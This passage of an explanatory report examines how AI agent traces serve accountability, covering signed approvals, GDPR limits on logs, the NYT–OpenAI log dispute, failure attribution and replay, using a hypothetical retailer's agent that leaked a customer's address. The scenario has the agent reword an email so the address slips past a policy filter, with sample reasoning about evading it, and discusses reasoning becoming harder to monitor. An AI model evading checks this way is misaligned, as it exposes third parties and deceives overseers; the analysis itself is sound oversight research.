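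People can also sign their own decisions. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that an approval carry the approver's own signature, tied to the specific action. If the employee signed a hash of the exact email with a key that only she controlled, the retailer could not invent her approval later or attach it to a different email. She could not easily deny her approval either, although the signature would not show that she had read the email.

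The strongest check is to compare the log with the records of the systems the agent acted on. *NovaFabric* reports one such comparison, from a different deployment than its main tests. The system's record of model calls matched the model provider's record exactly in all 13 time periods compared. This is good evidence that the capture was complete under those conditions, though only for model calls.

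The scheme in *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) would make this kind of comparison routine. Each service an agent calls would use its own key to sign a receipt for what it received and returned. The service would encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner could read it, and publish it in a public log. Neither the agent nor the company operating it could forge a receipt without the service's key. But an agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts, and a service could collude with the operator. Figuera also concedes that services currently have no reason to take part.

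The design suits a person whose agent runs on somebody else's computers, but it suits the second customer less well because the retailer both owns and operates the support agent. The receipts would be encrypted for the retailer, so she would need its cooperation or a court order to read them.

In her case, the best independent evidence of the email is the copy in the first customer's inbox, which the retailer can't edit. Opening the file may have left no trace outside the retailer's own systems, but if another company hosts the customer database, that company's access log could confirm that the agent opened it. The approval probably has no outside record, so the employee's own signature would help most there.

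## Limiting the personal data that traces hold

An agent's trace can contain a lot of personal data, and the methods that protect a trace against tampering also make it hard to remove anything from it. If the retailer stores the text of its emails in a hash chain, the chain contains another copy of the second customer's address. Deleting that copy would make the record look tampered with.

### Whose data a trace holds

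If the retailer recorded everything, the trace would contain data about several people, only one of whom had written to the agent.

| Person | What the trace might contain |
|---|---|
| First customer | Her name, her order, her message and anything she adds to it |
| Second customer | Her address and whatever else is in the file that the agent opened |
| Employee who approved the email | Her identity, her decision, her working hours and how long she looked at each email |
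| Support manager | When he authorised the agent, and to do what |
| Courier's driver | Notes about the mistaken delivery |

The first customer might mention that the parcel contains her insulin. The trace would then include health data, which European law protects more strictly than ordinary personal data. The second customer has no reason to suspect that the trace exists.

*Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in agents, notes that sensitive information can leak through an agent's queries, intermediate results, memory and messages to other agents, as well as its final answer. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured some of these leaks in 1,000 invented tasks, counting a leak whenever private information appeared somewhere the task did not require it. They found leaks in 27.2% of final outputs but 68.8% of the messages between agents. In one healthcare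 workflow, a scheduling agent wrote a harmless appointment confirmation, but its message to another agent contained the patient's complete medical record. The tested models, such as GPT-4o, are old, and current ones may leak less. Still, the retailer could not tell what its traces contain by checking only the emails it sends.

Traces can also contain passwords and access keys, and a single key may be enough to open a customer database. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) searched 102,233 records from 45 real sessions with coding agents and found strings resembling credentials in 1,326 records, spread over 16 sessions. They were highly confident about only 208 matches, which came from five distinct keys.

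Traces also reveal employees' habits. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) describes software that uses recorded sessions to simulate how a particular person instructs a coding agent, and warns that somebody could use such software to imitate that person without their knowledge.

### Reusing a debugging trace to judge people

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person. If the retailer replaced the second customer's name with her account number, the law would still cover the trace, because the retailer can look the number up.

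Under the GDPR's rule of purpose limitation, a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. To decide whether a new use is compatible, the company must consider how closely that use relates to the original purpose, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the people concerned, and any safeguards.

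Suppose the retailer tells its staff that it records traces to find faults in the agent, and a manager later uses the approval times to decide whom to dismiss. This use is probably incompatible with the stated purpose, because dismissals have little to do with finding faults, the staff would not expect it, and its consequences are severe. In its security guide, the CNIL, France's data protection authority, similarly treats using system logs to count employees' working hours as a misuse.

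Using the same trace to answer the second customer's complaint is easier to justify. The GDPR requires the retailer to show that it handles personal data lawfully, and customers would expect it to investigate a leak. The justification would be stronger if the retailer had named this purpose before it started recording. The purpose would need to be more specific than "accountability", such as "checking that an employee approved each email before the agent sent it", so that the retailer could work out which fields it needs and who should see them.

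### How much to record and for how long

The GDPR also requires data minimisation, which means personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for its purpose. Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep complete inputs and outputs for investigators, but leave balancing this against privacy to future work. They have a good reason, since nobody knows before an incident which detail will matter. But the retailer may handle thousands of harmless questions a day, and it would struggle to show that it needs every customer's words when a smaller record could settle most complaints.

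Minimisation can involve adding some data to a trace as well as removing some. A trace without the approval is inadequate for judging whether the retailer followed its own rule, so the retailer might have to add the approver's identity while dropping the customers' messages. Deleting data to protect privacy can also hinder oversight. A British police force that used face recognition deleted the images of people the system had not matched, which made it harder to assess whether the system was fair.

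The GDPR requires companies to delete personal data, or make it anonymous, once they no longer need it, but it sets no fixed retention period. The CNIL's 2021 recommendation on logging suggests keeping most logs for six months to a year, which fits with the AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems. Legal claims can come much later. In Germany, for example, the ordinary limitation period is three years, and it usually starts at the end of the year in which the claimant learned of the facts.

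The retailer could keep the full text of each run for 30 days and a short record of each approval for three years. If somebody complained about a run, it could keep that run's text until the dispute ended. A customer who discovered the leak on day 31 would be too late, because the full text would already be deleted, but keeping everyone's messages for three years to cover that case would be hard to defend.

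### Erasure requests

People can ask a company to erase their data, for example when the company no longer needs it. The company can refuse if it needs the data to comply with a duty under EU or national law, or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. These exceptions would let the retailer keep the leaked email while the second customer pursued her complaint, but not keep every customer's messages because one of them might sue.

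The second customer may want the trace kept as evidence but not used for anything else. Under the GDPR's right to restriction, she can require the retailer to keep her data and stop most other uses if the retailer no longer needs it but she needs it for a legal claim. Engineers would then normally need her consent to use the data to debug the agent.

A company can't avoid these duties by choosing a log that nobody can edit. In its April 2025 draft guidelines on blockchains, the European Data Protection Board rejects technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR. It also advises against storing personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles. The retailer would have even less of an excuse, because it controls its own log.

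### How recording changes work

Some of the best evidence on how record-keeping affects staff comes from a survey in *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 400 professionals with software experience through an online panel and selected 100 who worked with algorithmic systems. These respondents came from 21 countries, and most had no more than five years' experience.

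Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and 31% reported keeping records for legal or regulatory compliance. Only 18% considered reuse of the data a concern. One respondent complained that the GDPR and other rules "require endless retention of business activity records", which is nearly the opposite of what the GDPR requires.

Record-keeping had changed 58 of the organisations, and respondents from 50 of these thought the change was for the better. Some said employees had become more careful. But 23 respondents reported that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. In one organisation, people altered data in bulk to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. Other respondents described staff as depressed or less active, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling".

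The survey covers algorithmic systems in general, not just agents, and the respondents were describing their colleagues. It is good evidence that these effects occur but weak evidence of how common they are. If the retailer's employee knew that her manager was timing her approvals, she might leave each email open for 30 seconds without reading it. The trace would then make her look more careful than she was, and a court relying on it could reach the wrong conclusion.

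European law limits this kind of monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer read an employee's messages on an account the employee had opened for work. The European Court of Human Rights found that the national courts had not properly checked whether the employer had warned him about the monitoring and its extent, whether it had good reasons, and whether a less intrusive method would have been enough. The GDPR also allows countries to add their own rules for employment. In Germany, employers generally need the works council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. A trace with approval times can be used this way even if the retailer wants it only for debugging.

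The employee's privacy can also conflict with the second customer's wish for an explanation. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the EU's Court of Justice decided that people can find out when and why a company's staff consulted their data, but normally not who did so, unless they need the name to exercise their rights. The second customer could therefore expect to learn when and why the agent opened her file, but perhaps not who approved the email. The retailer could prepare for this by logging the approver as "employee 17" and keeping the name in a separate file.

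### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

The copyright case between *The New York Times* and OpenAI shows how a court can turn operational logs into evidence. The newspaper sued in December 2023, and other publishers have joined the case. They want to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles, which users' conversations may show.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. According to The Decoder, the order was a precaution against losing evidence, and some companies saw the longer storage as a possible breach of their contracts with OpenAI. Gülen (2025) reports in *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats* that OpenAI also argued that the order conflicted with the GDPR, but confuses this order with a later one. An American order does not by itself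 create a duty under EU or member state law, so a company in OpenAI's position would probably have to rely on the GDPR's exception for legal claims. OpenAI's obligation to keep newly deleted chats ended in September 2025.

OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* states that the newspaper at first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, or 0.5% of its logs according to the National Law Review, and the publishers agreed. The chats were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample excluded business customers' chats.

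In October 2025, OpenAI changed its position and proposed to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected this on 7 November and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the claims. Wang thought even unrelated chats could bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence.

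District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he agreed that users were protected by the limit of 20 million chats, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order already in force. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to remove identifying details from another 88 million logs and produce them, the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reported.

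The two sides now disagree about how well the redacted sample represents the original logs. In July 2026, the publishers, filing jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had deleted or compressed billions of chats and redacted the sample so heavily that it was "unusable". OpenAI has used the sample in its own defence. Its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that on 2 November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could decide issues without a trial.

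These are chat logs, but a court could treat an agent's traces the same way. The retailer can promise customers to delete their messages after 30 days, but a judge can order it to keep them for a dispute that doesn't involve those customers. Ryan Kriger, a university lecturer, argues in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy would not have collected so much data. Collecting less would have protected users better than redacting chats afterwards, but OpenAI would have had no sample to support its argument that verbatim copying is rare.

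### Removing content but keeping structure

OpenTelemetry recommends storing message text separately from spans. Khan and K S go further by filtering data before it enters their permanent log. The filter admits only listed fields, excludes messages and tool output by default, and replaces credentials with placeholders. The resulting log was a fifth of the size of the raw transcripts and contained no detectable credentials, but nobody can later recover what the filter removed.

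In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much content a trace can lose before engineers can no longer use it. They ran three data-processing workflows with invented customers and planted faults, such as fetching the wrong customer's records. They exported each trace in 15 ways and checked, for each export, whether a diagnostic program could correct the output and whether an attacker could identify the customer.

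| Export | Correct output after the program's attempt (of 210 faulty runs) | Customer's full identifier or email address still recoverable (of 240 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 210 | 240 |
| Redaction of text that looks like an identifier | 140 | 163 |
| Counts, settings and other metadata only | 115 | 0 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 |
| New pseudonyms for each run | 210 | 0 |

Ordinary redaction did badly on both measures because it removed identifiers that the program needed to compare but missed others, such as an encoded email address in a notification. A comparison fact gives the result of the comparison instead of the identifiers, for example that none of the records belong to the customer in the request, while pseudonyms let the program make the comparison itself.

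The retailer could record that only one of the two files its agent opened belonged to the customer who had written in. This would help an engineer find the cause, and the second customer would learn something important without her address being copied. But somebody has to think of the right comparison in advance. A different diagnostic program gave a correct output in 39 of 42 faulty runs when it used comparison facts, and in all 42 when it used pseudonyms.

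Neither method guarantees anonymity. An attacker who already knew how many records each customer had could identify the customer in 97 of the 240 runs, whichever export was used. Removing seven fields that contained counts stopped this attack. The pseudonyms were also designed for the kinds of identifier that the attacks looked for, so real data might leak in other ways.

### Filtering by consent

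*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which scientists use agents to run large computations. The platform asks each user whether it may record the text of her conversations, with no answer selected in advance, and stores her choice as an attribute on every span. The collector, the program that receives the traces, removes the content of any trace that lacks her consent. If the software cannot read her choice, it treats her as having refused.

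The platform always records usage figures, such as token counts and the duration of tool calls. It also records whether a run failed, whether the user asked the agent for help and whether a later attempt worked. Engineers can therefore still see which problems recur, but they may not be able to see why for users who refused.

Consent works less well for the retailer. The first customer can't consent on behalf of the second, whose address is the most sensitive item in the trace. The employee's consent might not be valid, because employees often don't feel free to refuse their employer. If she were free to refuse, she could keep her approval out of the record. Consent is therefore better suited to optional debugging data than to a record of who approved what.

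### Commitments to removed text

A salted commitment lets an auditor check a text that is not in the log. For each text m, the recorder picks a long random number r, called a salt, and writes only this value to the log:

c = H(r, m)

It keeps the text and the salt in a separate store. If the retailer later shows an auditor the email and the salt, the auditor can recompute c and confirm that this is the email the recorder received. If the retailer erases both, the hash chain remains intact because it covers only c.

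The salt is necessary because addresses are easy to guess. Without it, somebody could hash every address in the country within minutes and look for a match. The retailer could also commit to each part of the email separately, so that it could show a judge the rest of the email without revealing the address.

CNIL's 2018 guidance on blockchains recommends storing personal data as cryptographic commitments. It says that deleting the information needed to verify a commitment comes close to erasing the data, but leaves open whether the two are legally equivalent.

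The main drawback is that a commitment is of little use once the text is gone. A dishonest retailer could erase an embarrassing email and claim to be protecting privacy. If it erased only its own copy and kept the salt, an auditor could still check the copy in the first customer's inbox against the commitment. But anyone with the salt could test guesses at the address, so the retailer would not have fully erased the address.

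### Deletion by destroying the key

The retailer could instead encrypt personal data before logging it and destroy the key when the data must be deleted. This makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including backups and copies held by auditors, without changing the log. It does not affect unencrypted copies, such as an email that an engineer pasted into a bug report. The encrypted data would also still be readable if somebody had kept a copy of the key or later broke the encryption.

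Giving each customer her own key to handle erasure requests would have failed in this case. The software would probably have encrypted the email with the first customer's key because it was addressed to her, so destroying the second customer's key would have left the second customer's address readable. A separate key for each run avoids this problem, but destroying it erases everyone's data from that run.

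Destroying a key is also a quick way to destroy evidence. The retailer should log each key's destruction, require a second person to approve it, and suspend all key destruction when a dispute is likely.

### A plan for the retailer's run

The retailer could combine these methods as follows. The periods are only examples.

| Data | Treatment | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Times, versions, tool names, policy decisions and whose files the agent opened, using pseudonyms | Readable in the tamper-evident log | Three years |
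| The approval | "Employee 17" in the log, with the name in a restricted file | Three years |
| Both versions of the email | Commitments in the log. The text and salts are in a separate store, encrypted with a key for this run. | 30 days, or until any dispute ends |
| The first customer's message and the model's prompts | Encrypted in the same store, open only to engineers working on a fault | 30 days, or until any dispute ends |

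If the second customer complained in the second week, the retailer could keep the key and give an investigator the exact email that its employee approved. If she complained after three months, the text would be gone, but the log would still show that the agent had opened her file while answering somebody else, that the policy check had blocked a draft, and that employee 17 had approved the next version. The first customer might still have the email in her inbox, but without the salt nobody could use the commitment to confirm that it was the version the employee had approved.

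## Reading the record for cause, reasons and responsibility

Suppose the second customer complains while the retailer still has the full trace and the text of both emails. People who read them will want to know which step caused the leak, why the agent took that step and who is responsible. The trace is better evidence of cause than of reasons, and it is weakest on responsibility. A reader who finds the faulty step may wrongly assume that she also knows who is to blame.

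### What counts as the faulty step

Researchers call the search for the step that made a run fail "failure attribution", but they define that step differently. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that if a later component was supposed to catch the mistake, the faulty step is the one where that component missed it.

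The table applies these definitions to the retailer's run, assuming that the agent had a good reason to open the second file.

| Definition | Faulty step | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The first draft | A draft without the address would have passed the check and done no harm. |
| Barke and colleagues | The rewrite | The policy check stopped the first draft, but nothing stopped the second. |
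| Chen and colleagues | The approval | The employee could still have rejected the email, and checking it was her job. |

An engineer can accept any of these answers, because each identifies a place where a change might help. A forum has to be more careful, because an automated report that labels the approval as the faulty step may look like a finding against the employee, when the label follows from the definition.

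Reading traces by hand is slow. In Zhang and colleagues' study, three experts spent about 84 hours labelling 184 failures and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. In Barke and colleagues' study, annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes per run.

Experts also disagree about which steps are faulty. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts mark the faulty steps in 289 runs without telling them what a good run should look like, and the experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one case, one expert expected the agents to search the web first, while another would have accepted an attempt to write code. Barke and colleagues' annotators, who worked from common definitions and guidelines, agreed much more closely. Whoever reads the retailer's trace therefore needs to know how the retailer expected its agent to answer a question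 about a misdelivered parcel, and the trace won't contain that expectation unless somebody wrote it down.

### Automated attribution

Zhang and colleagues also asked language models to find the faulty steps. In 2025, their best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, on the same benchmark, Who&When. These models did better, naming the right step in 43% to 52% of the short runs, which averaged nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of the long ones, which averaged 29.

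Specialised methods can do somewhat better. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) filters out irrelevant steps before a model judges the rest, and reports 50.0% accuracy in identifying the step at fault and 72.3% in identifying the agent. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the model a graph of how steps influenced one another. It found the exact step in 55.2% of cases and came within three steps in 84%. The graph helped most with errors late in a run, where the consequences of a mistake can hide its origin.

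Barke and colleagues' tool, AgentRx, checks the run against rules before a model judges it. It generates the rules from the agent's tool descriptions, any written policy and the run so far. In one example, an agent reported that a shop had 11 T-shirt options, and AgentRx produced a rule that checked this number by counting the options in the tool's response. AgentRx then gives a language model the broken rules and the evidence for each, and the model names the faulty step and the type of failure. The table compares AgentRx's best configuration in each setting with the same model given only the trace.

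| Setting | Median steps per run | Right step, model alone | Right step, AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in cloud services | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier benchmarks | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Retail customer service | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |

The 82.5% comes from runs so short that the model did nearly as well without help. Retail customer service is closest to the retailer's case, and there AgentRx was wrong more often than right. Some of its errors came from rule violations that were real but irrelevant to the failure. In one run, an agent planned all its later steps as if it had downloaded a PDF, which it hadn't. AgentRx blamed a safety filter that blocked the agent at step 51, long after the run had gone wrong. The retailer's trace could mislead in the same way, because the only error it records is the block that worked.

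The trace's contents also matter. Chen and colleagues found that their best method for reading traces identified the right step about 30% of the time when it had the agents' inputs and a description of the system, but 17% when it had only the outputs. By default, OpenTelemetry records neither inputs nor outputs, so the retailer's engineers would need to opt in to recording outputs to get even the lower figure.

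### High scores that mean less than they seem to

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher score for finding the right step, 90.9%, using a program that ranks the steps of a run by the words and word fragments in them. That score was on Who&When Pro, a collection of runs into which researchers had injected errors. On Chen and colleagues' benchmark, where the failures arose naturally, the same method scored 27.1%.

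*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) offers a likely explanation. In two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro, a classifier that read the reasoning at each step separately found the injected error in 95% to 100% of runs. The injected text apparently differs from the text around it. A program that detects this difference may be bad at working out how one mistake led to another. It also may not help find a mistake that was not injected, such as the one in the retailer's email.

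The position of the labelled step can also inflate scores. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time on the runs they examined. By replaying runs, they could confirm that a single action had made success impossible in only 66 of 596 cases (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent had stopped and handed the task back, so there was no decisive step to find, even if a forum insisted on one.

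Automated attribution still helps engineers decide where to look first. In Duan and colleagues' test on another set of natural failures, the right step was among the program's top three candidates 77.8% of the time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out faults in the test and the surrounding systems before blaming the agent, and recording the automated proposal separately from the conclusion that a person signs. Keeping the two separate matters even more when somebody could lose their job because of the conclusion.

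### Replaying a run with one step changed

A finished trace cannot show whether something caused the failure or merely happened alongside it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) therefore calls for testing any claim that part of an agent's history caused a failure. The tester restores the run to an intermediate point, changes only the part blamed, and lets the same agent continue.

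Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built such a test in a simulated back office of an online retailer, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and send emails. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the state just before that step and lets the original agent continue five times from the new action. As a placebo, it also lets the agent continue five times from its original action. The score, called causal repair, is

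successes with the new action ÷ 5 − successes with the original action ÷ 5

In one run, most models proposed replacing an incomplete email to a customer. With the better corrections, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five with the original email, a causal repair of 80 percentage points. Another model proposed changing a refund instead. None of its continuations succeeded, compared with three of five with the original refund, so it scored −60 points. The placebo is needed because agents often recover by luck. When the software replayed the agent's own action at a random step, 27.7% of continuations succeeded. The best of the 13 models that Canale and Soulis tested averaged 51.3 points, and five of the 62 failures could not be repaired by any model.

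The retailer's engineer could do something similar. Suppose she suspects that the policy check's vague error message led the model to hide the address in a sentence. She restores the run to the moment before the rewrite and generates 50 new versions with the original message and 50 with a clearer one. If the address appears in 31 of the first set and 4 of the second, she has good evidence that the vague message makes leaks more likely, and she should change it. But she has not shown that a clearer message would have prevented this particular leak, since 4 emails leaked the address even with the clearer message and 19 did not leak it even with the vague one. Canale and Soulis also concede that a repair can work without correcting the earliest cause.

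### Why a replay may not match the original

Agents are harder to replay than most programs. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) explains that a model's output is not exactly reproducible, tools read changing data, and a rerun rarely follows the same path over many steps. Providers also change the models they host, so *NovaFabric* treats rerunning a prompt a month later as a new experiment.

An engineer can avoid some of this by feeding the agent the responses its tools gave the first time. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) notes that a fixed list of responses is not enough if the agent makes a different request. Chawla and Koul's software takes some steps from the record and runs the rest live with new code. They tried it on six incidents with simulated models, and its tests rejected the faulty code and accepted the corrected code every time. This is a good way to check that a fix works,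 but it gives a forum less information about why the model behaved as it did.

Replays can also go wrong unnoticed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of a test program whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state five times. In all 24 cases, the five restored runs behaved identically. But they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time, because the saved state did not include the position of the random number generator. Restoring that position made all 24 match the original. The final results were the same throughout, so an investigator who compared only the results, or compared the restored runs only with each other, would have missed the problem.

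Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code of 71 failed runs. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched the originals on every check. Resetting the random number generator before each interaction raised this to 68. Most of the gap came from differences in the displayed text. When they compared only the databases and test results, 66 runs matched without the reset and 70 matched with it. In one case, two reconstructions matched on every check but differed in a hidden login credential. A later request with an old login token succeeded in one and failed in the other.

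The model's server can have hidden state too. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on seven families of openly available models in which the server's cache retained text from an abandoned attempt. The retained text changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though it was no longer in the prompt. A trace containing every prompt would not have revealed the cause.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp's remedy is to accompany any conclusion drawn from replay with a published measurement of how often unedited replays agree with the original run. If the retailer's expert tells a regulator that the rewrite caused the leak, the regulator should ask for that figure.

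### Recovering authorship when the log is missing

Replay needs a trace, but if the retailer has lost its logs, an investigator may have only the email. Implicit execution tracing is meant to identify which agent wrote a text from the text alone. In controlled experiments, Nian and colleagues partially recovered information about responsibility without conventional logs, but they accept that nobody can recreate evidence that was never captured. The technique could help where several agents contributed to one document. It would do little for the second customer, because nobody disputes that the support agent wrote the email, and its wording does not reveal who approved it.

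### Why the agent took the step

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the harness may be able to save it in the trace. Suppose the recorded reasoning before the rewrite contains this sentence: "The filter rejects addresses on separate lines, so I will put it in the text." This gives an engineer an excellent clue, which she can test by looking at how the check handles addresses and rerunning the step. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident also read agents' reasoning for clues.

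The same sentence is weak evidence to a forum that the agent deliberately evaded the rule, even though it may look like a confession, because the model may have written it without relying on it, or may have relied on something it never wrote down. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that models' ability to reason without writing the reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Recorded reasoning may therefore become less complete as models improve.

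Zheng and colleagues measured a related gap in small models, between the information in their internal activity and the information in their answers. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity to predict which step of a failed run was at fault. For one seven-billion-parameter model, a classifier was right in 47.6% of short runs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3%.

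Details that nobody would think to mention can also affect what a model does. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers presented a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The model explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was presented this way. If the retailer's agent repeated the address partly because its own first draft already contained it, the reasoning might not mention this, and only an experiment could show it.

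The retailer might not have the full reasoning anyway. Developers may hide it or provide only a summary, and readers cannot tell what the summary leaves out. The models in Canale and Soulis's test averaged between about 1,100 and 41,700 tokens (short pieces of text) of hidden reasoning per diagnosis.

A forum can still use the agent's reasoning as evidence about people. If the retailer's engineers had read dozens of similar sentences about getting round the filter and done nothing, the retailer could hardly call the leak unforeseeable.

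This use could make the record less useful to engineers, because penalising models for what they write in their reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. A retailer that feared embarrassing sentences might look for a model that writes fewer of them, and its engineers would lose their best clues. The AI Security Institute thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning, which is a good reason to keep it. The operator should label the reasoning as text written by the model, and take the facts of the run from the harness.

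### Cause, fix and fault

Even if a careful replay establishes that the rewrite was the faulty step, the easiest fix might be elsewhere. An engineer could change one line of code so that the file tool returns only a town name. That change would have prevented this leak whatever the model and the policy check did.

Neither finding settles who was at fault. Most people would blame the retailer if the agent's supplier had warned it to limit what the tool returns and a manager had postponed the change to save a week. They would blame the supplier if it had known about the danger and concealed it. The trace would be identical in both cases. An investigator could follow delegation identifiers from the email to the support manager who authorised the agent, but not to the manager who postponed the fix.

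Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) gives these distinctions a mathematical form. It defines a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1 ÷ (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on what that person did. If a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, each of her supporters has a degree of 1, because any of them could have changed the result. If she wins by 11 to 0, five other votes would have to change first, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6.

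The retailer's leak required three failures: the model wrote the address, the policy check missed it and the employee approved the email. Avoiding any one of them would have prevented the leak, so k is zero and each has a degree of 1. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead uses the Shapley value to divide the credit for a failure among steps that interact. Each failure would get 1/3 because the leak required all three. Both calculations are correct, but neither distinguishes a hurried employee from a badly written filter.

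Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected given what she believed, or ought to have believed. If the employee had good reason to think that only one email in 1,000 contained another customer's address, and that she was the last safeguard, her degree of blame would be about 0.001. A manager who knew that the file tool was almost certain to cause a leak would have a degree close to 1. To assign blame this way, a forum has to establish what each person knew or should have known, and a trace contains very little about that.

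### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human, even one who had little control over what happened. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, and so protects the system and the organisation behind it. In one of her cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, many people blamed the operators, but an indicator light had misled them. It showed that the controls had signalled a valve to close, but the valve was stuck open.

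The employee who approved the retailer's email is in a similar position. She was the last person who could have stopped it, and she may be the only person named in a trace with an approval field. The record would show that "employee 17" spent less than nine seconds on the email. It would not name the manager who decided how many emails she had to approve, or the designer who made the approval screen show only the first few lines. Accountability requires adding the approver to the trace, but if the retailer adds nothing else about the people involved, this may make the crumple zone worse.

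Hindsight adds to the problem. Canale and Soulis compared how well four models repaired failed runs afterwards with how well they intervened in the same runs live, without knowing which would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points afterwards and 30.6 live. The other three models showed no clear difference, so this is limited evidence even about models. Still, a reader who knows that the email contained a stranger's address should be slow to conclude that the employee must have noticed it.

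Elish's argument does not always excuse the nearest human. If the employee had proper training, a readable screen and plenty of time, but approved the email unread because she wanted to leave early, she would deserve some of the blame. Deciding whether she deserves blame requires facts that no trace of the agent's run would contain.

| Judgement | Facts needed | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Was the employee careless? | Her training, her workload that day and how the screen displayed long emails | Training records, rotas, the approval software, her own account |
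| Was she free to reject the email? | Her authority, and how managers treated staff who rejected emails or worked slowly | Job descriptions, bonus rules, colleagues |
| Should the retailer have foreseen the leak? | Earlier complaints, test results and warnings | Complaint files, bug reports, letters from the supplier |
| Does the supplier share the fault? | What it knew, promised and disclosed | The contract, the product's documentation, the supplier's staff |
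| How serious was the harm? | Who the second customer is, and what the first customer did with the address | The two customers |

The retailer's software could log a few of these facts as they arise, such as how many emails were waiting when the employee approved this one. A queue of 140 would help to explain her haste, but the log would not show that her bonus depended on clearing it. The software would be even less able to record how serious the harm was. If the second customer had moved house to escape a violent former partner, and the first customer knew him, the same email could put her life in danger.

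## An investigation that relied on engineering traces: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In August 2026, three outside researchers tried to work out what more than a thousand AI agents had done during a cyberattack, mainly by reading the agents' traces. OpenAI had made the traces for its own research, so the investigation is a rare public test of whether outsiders can base their judgements on such records.

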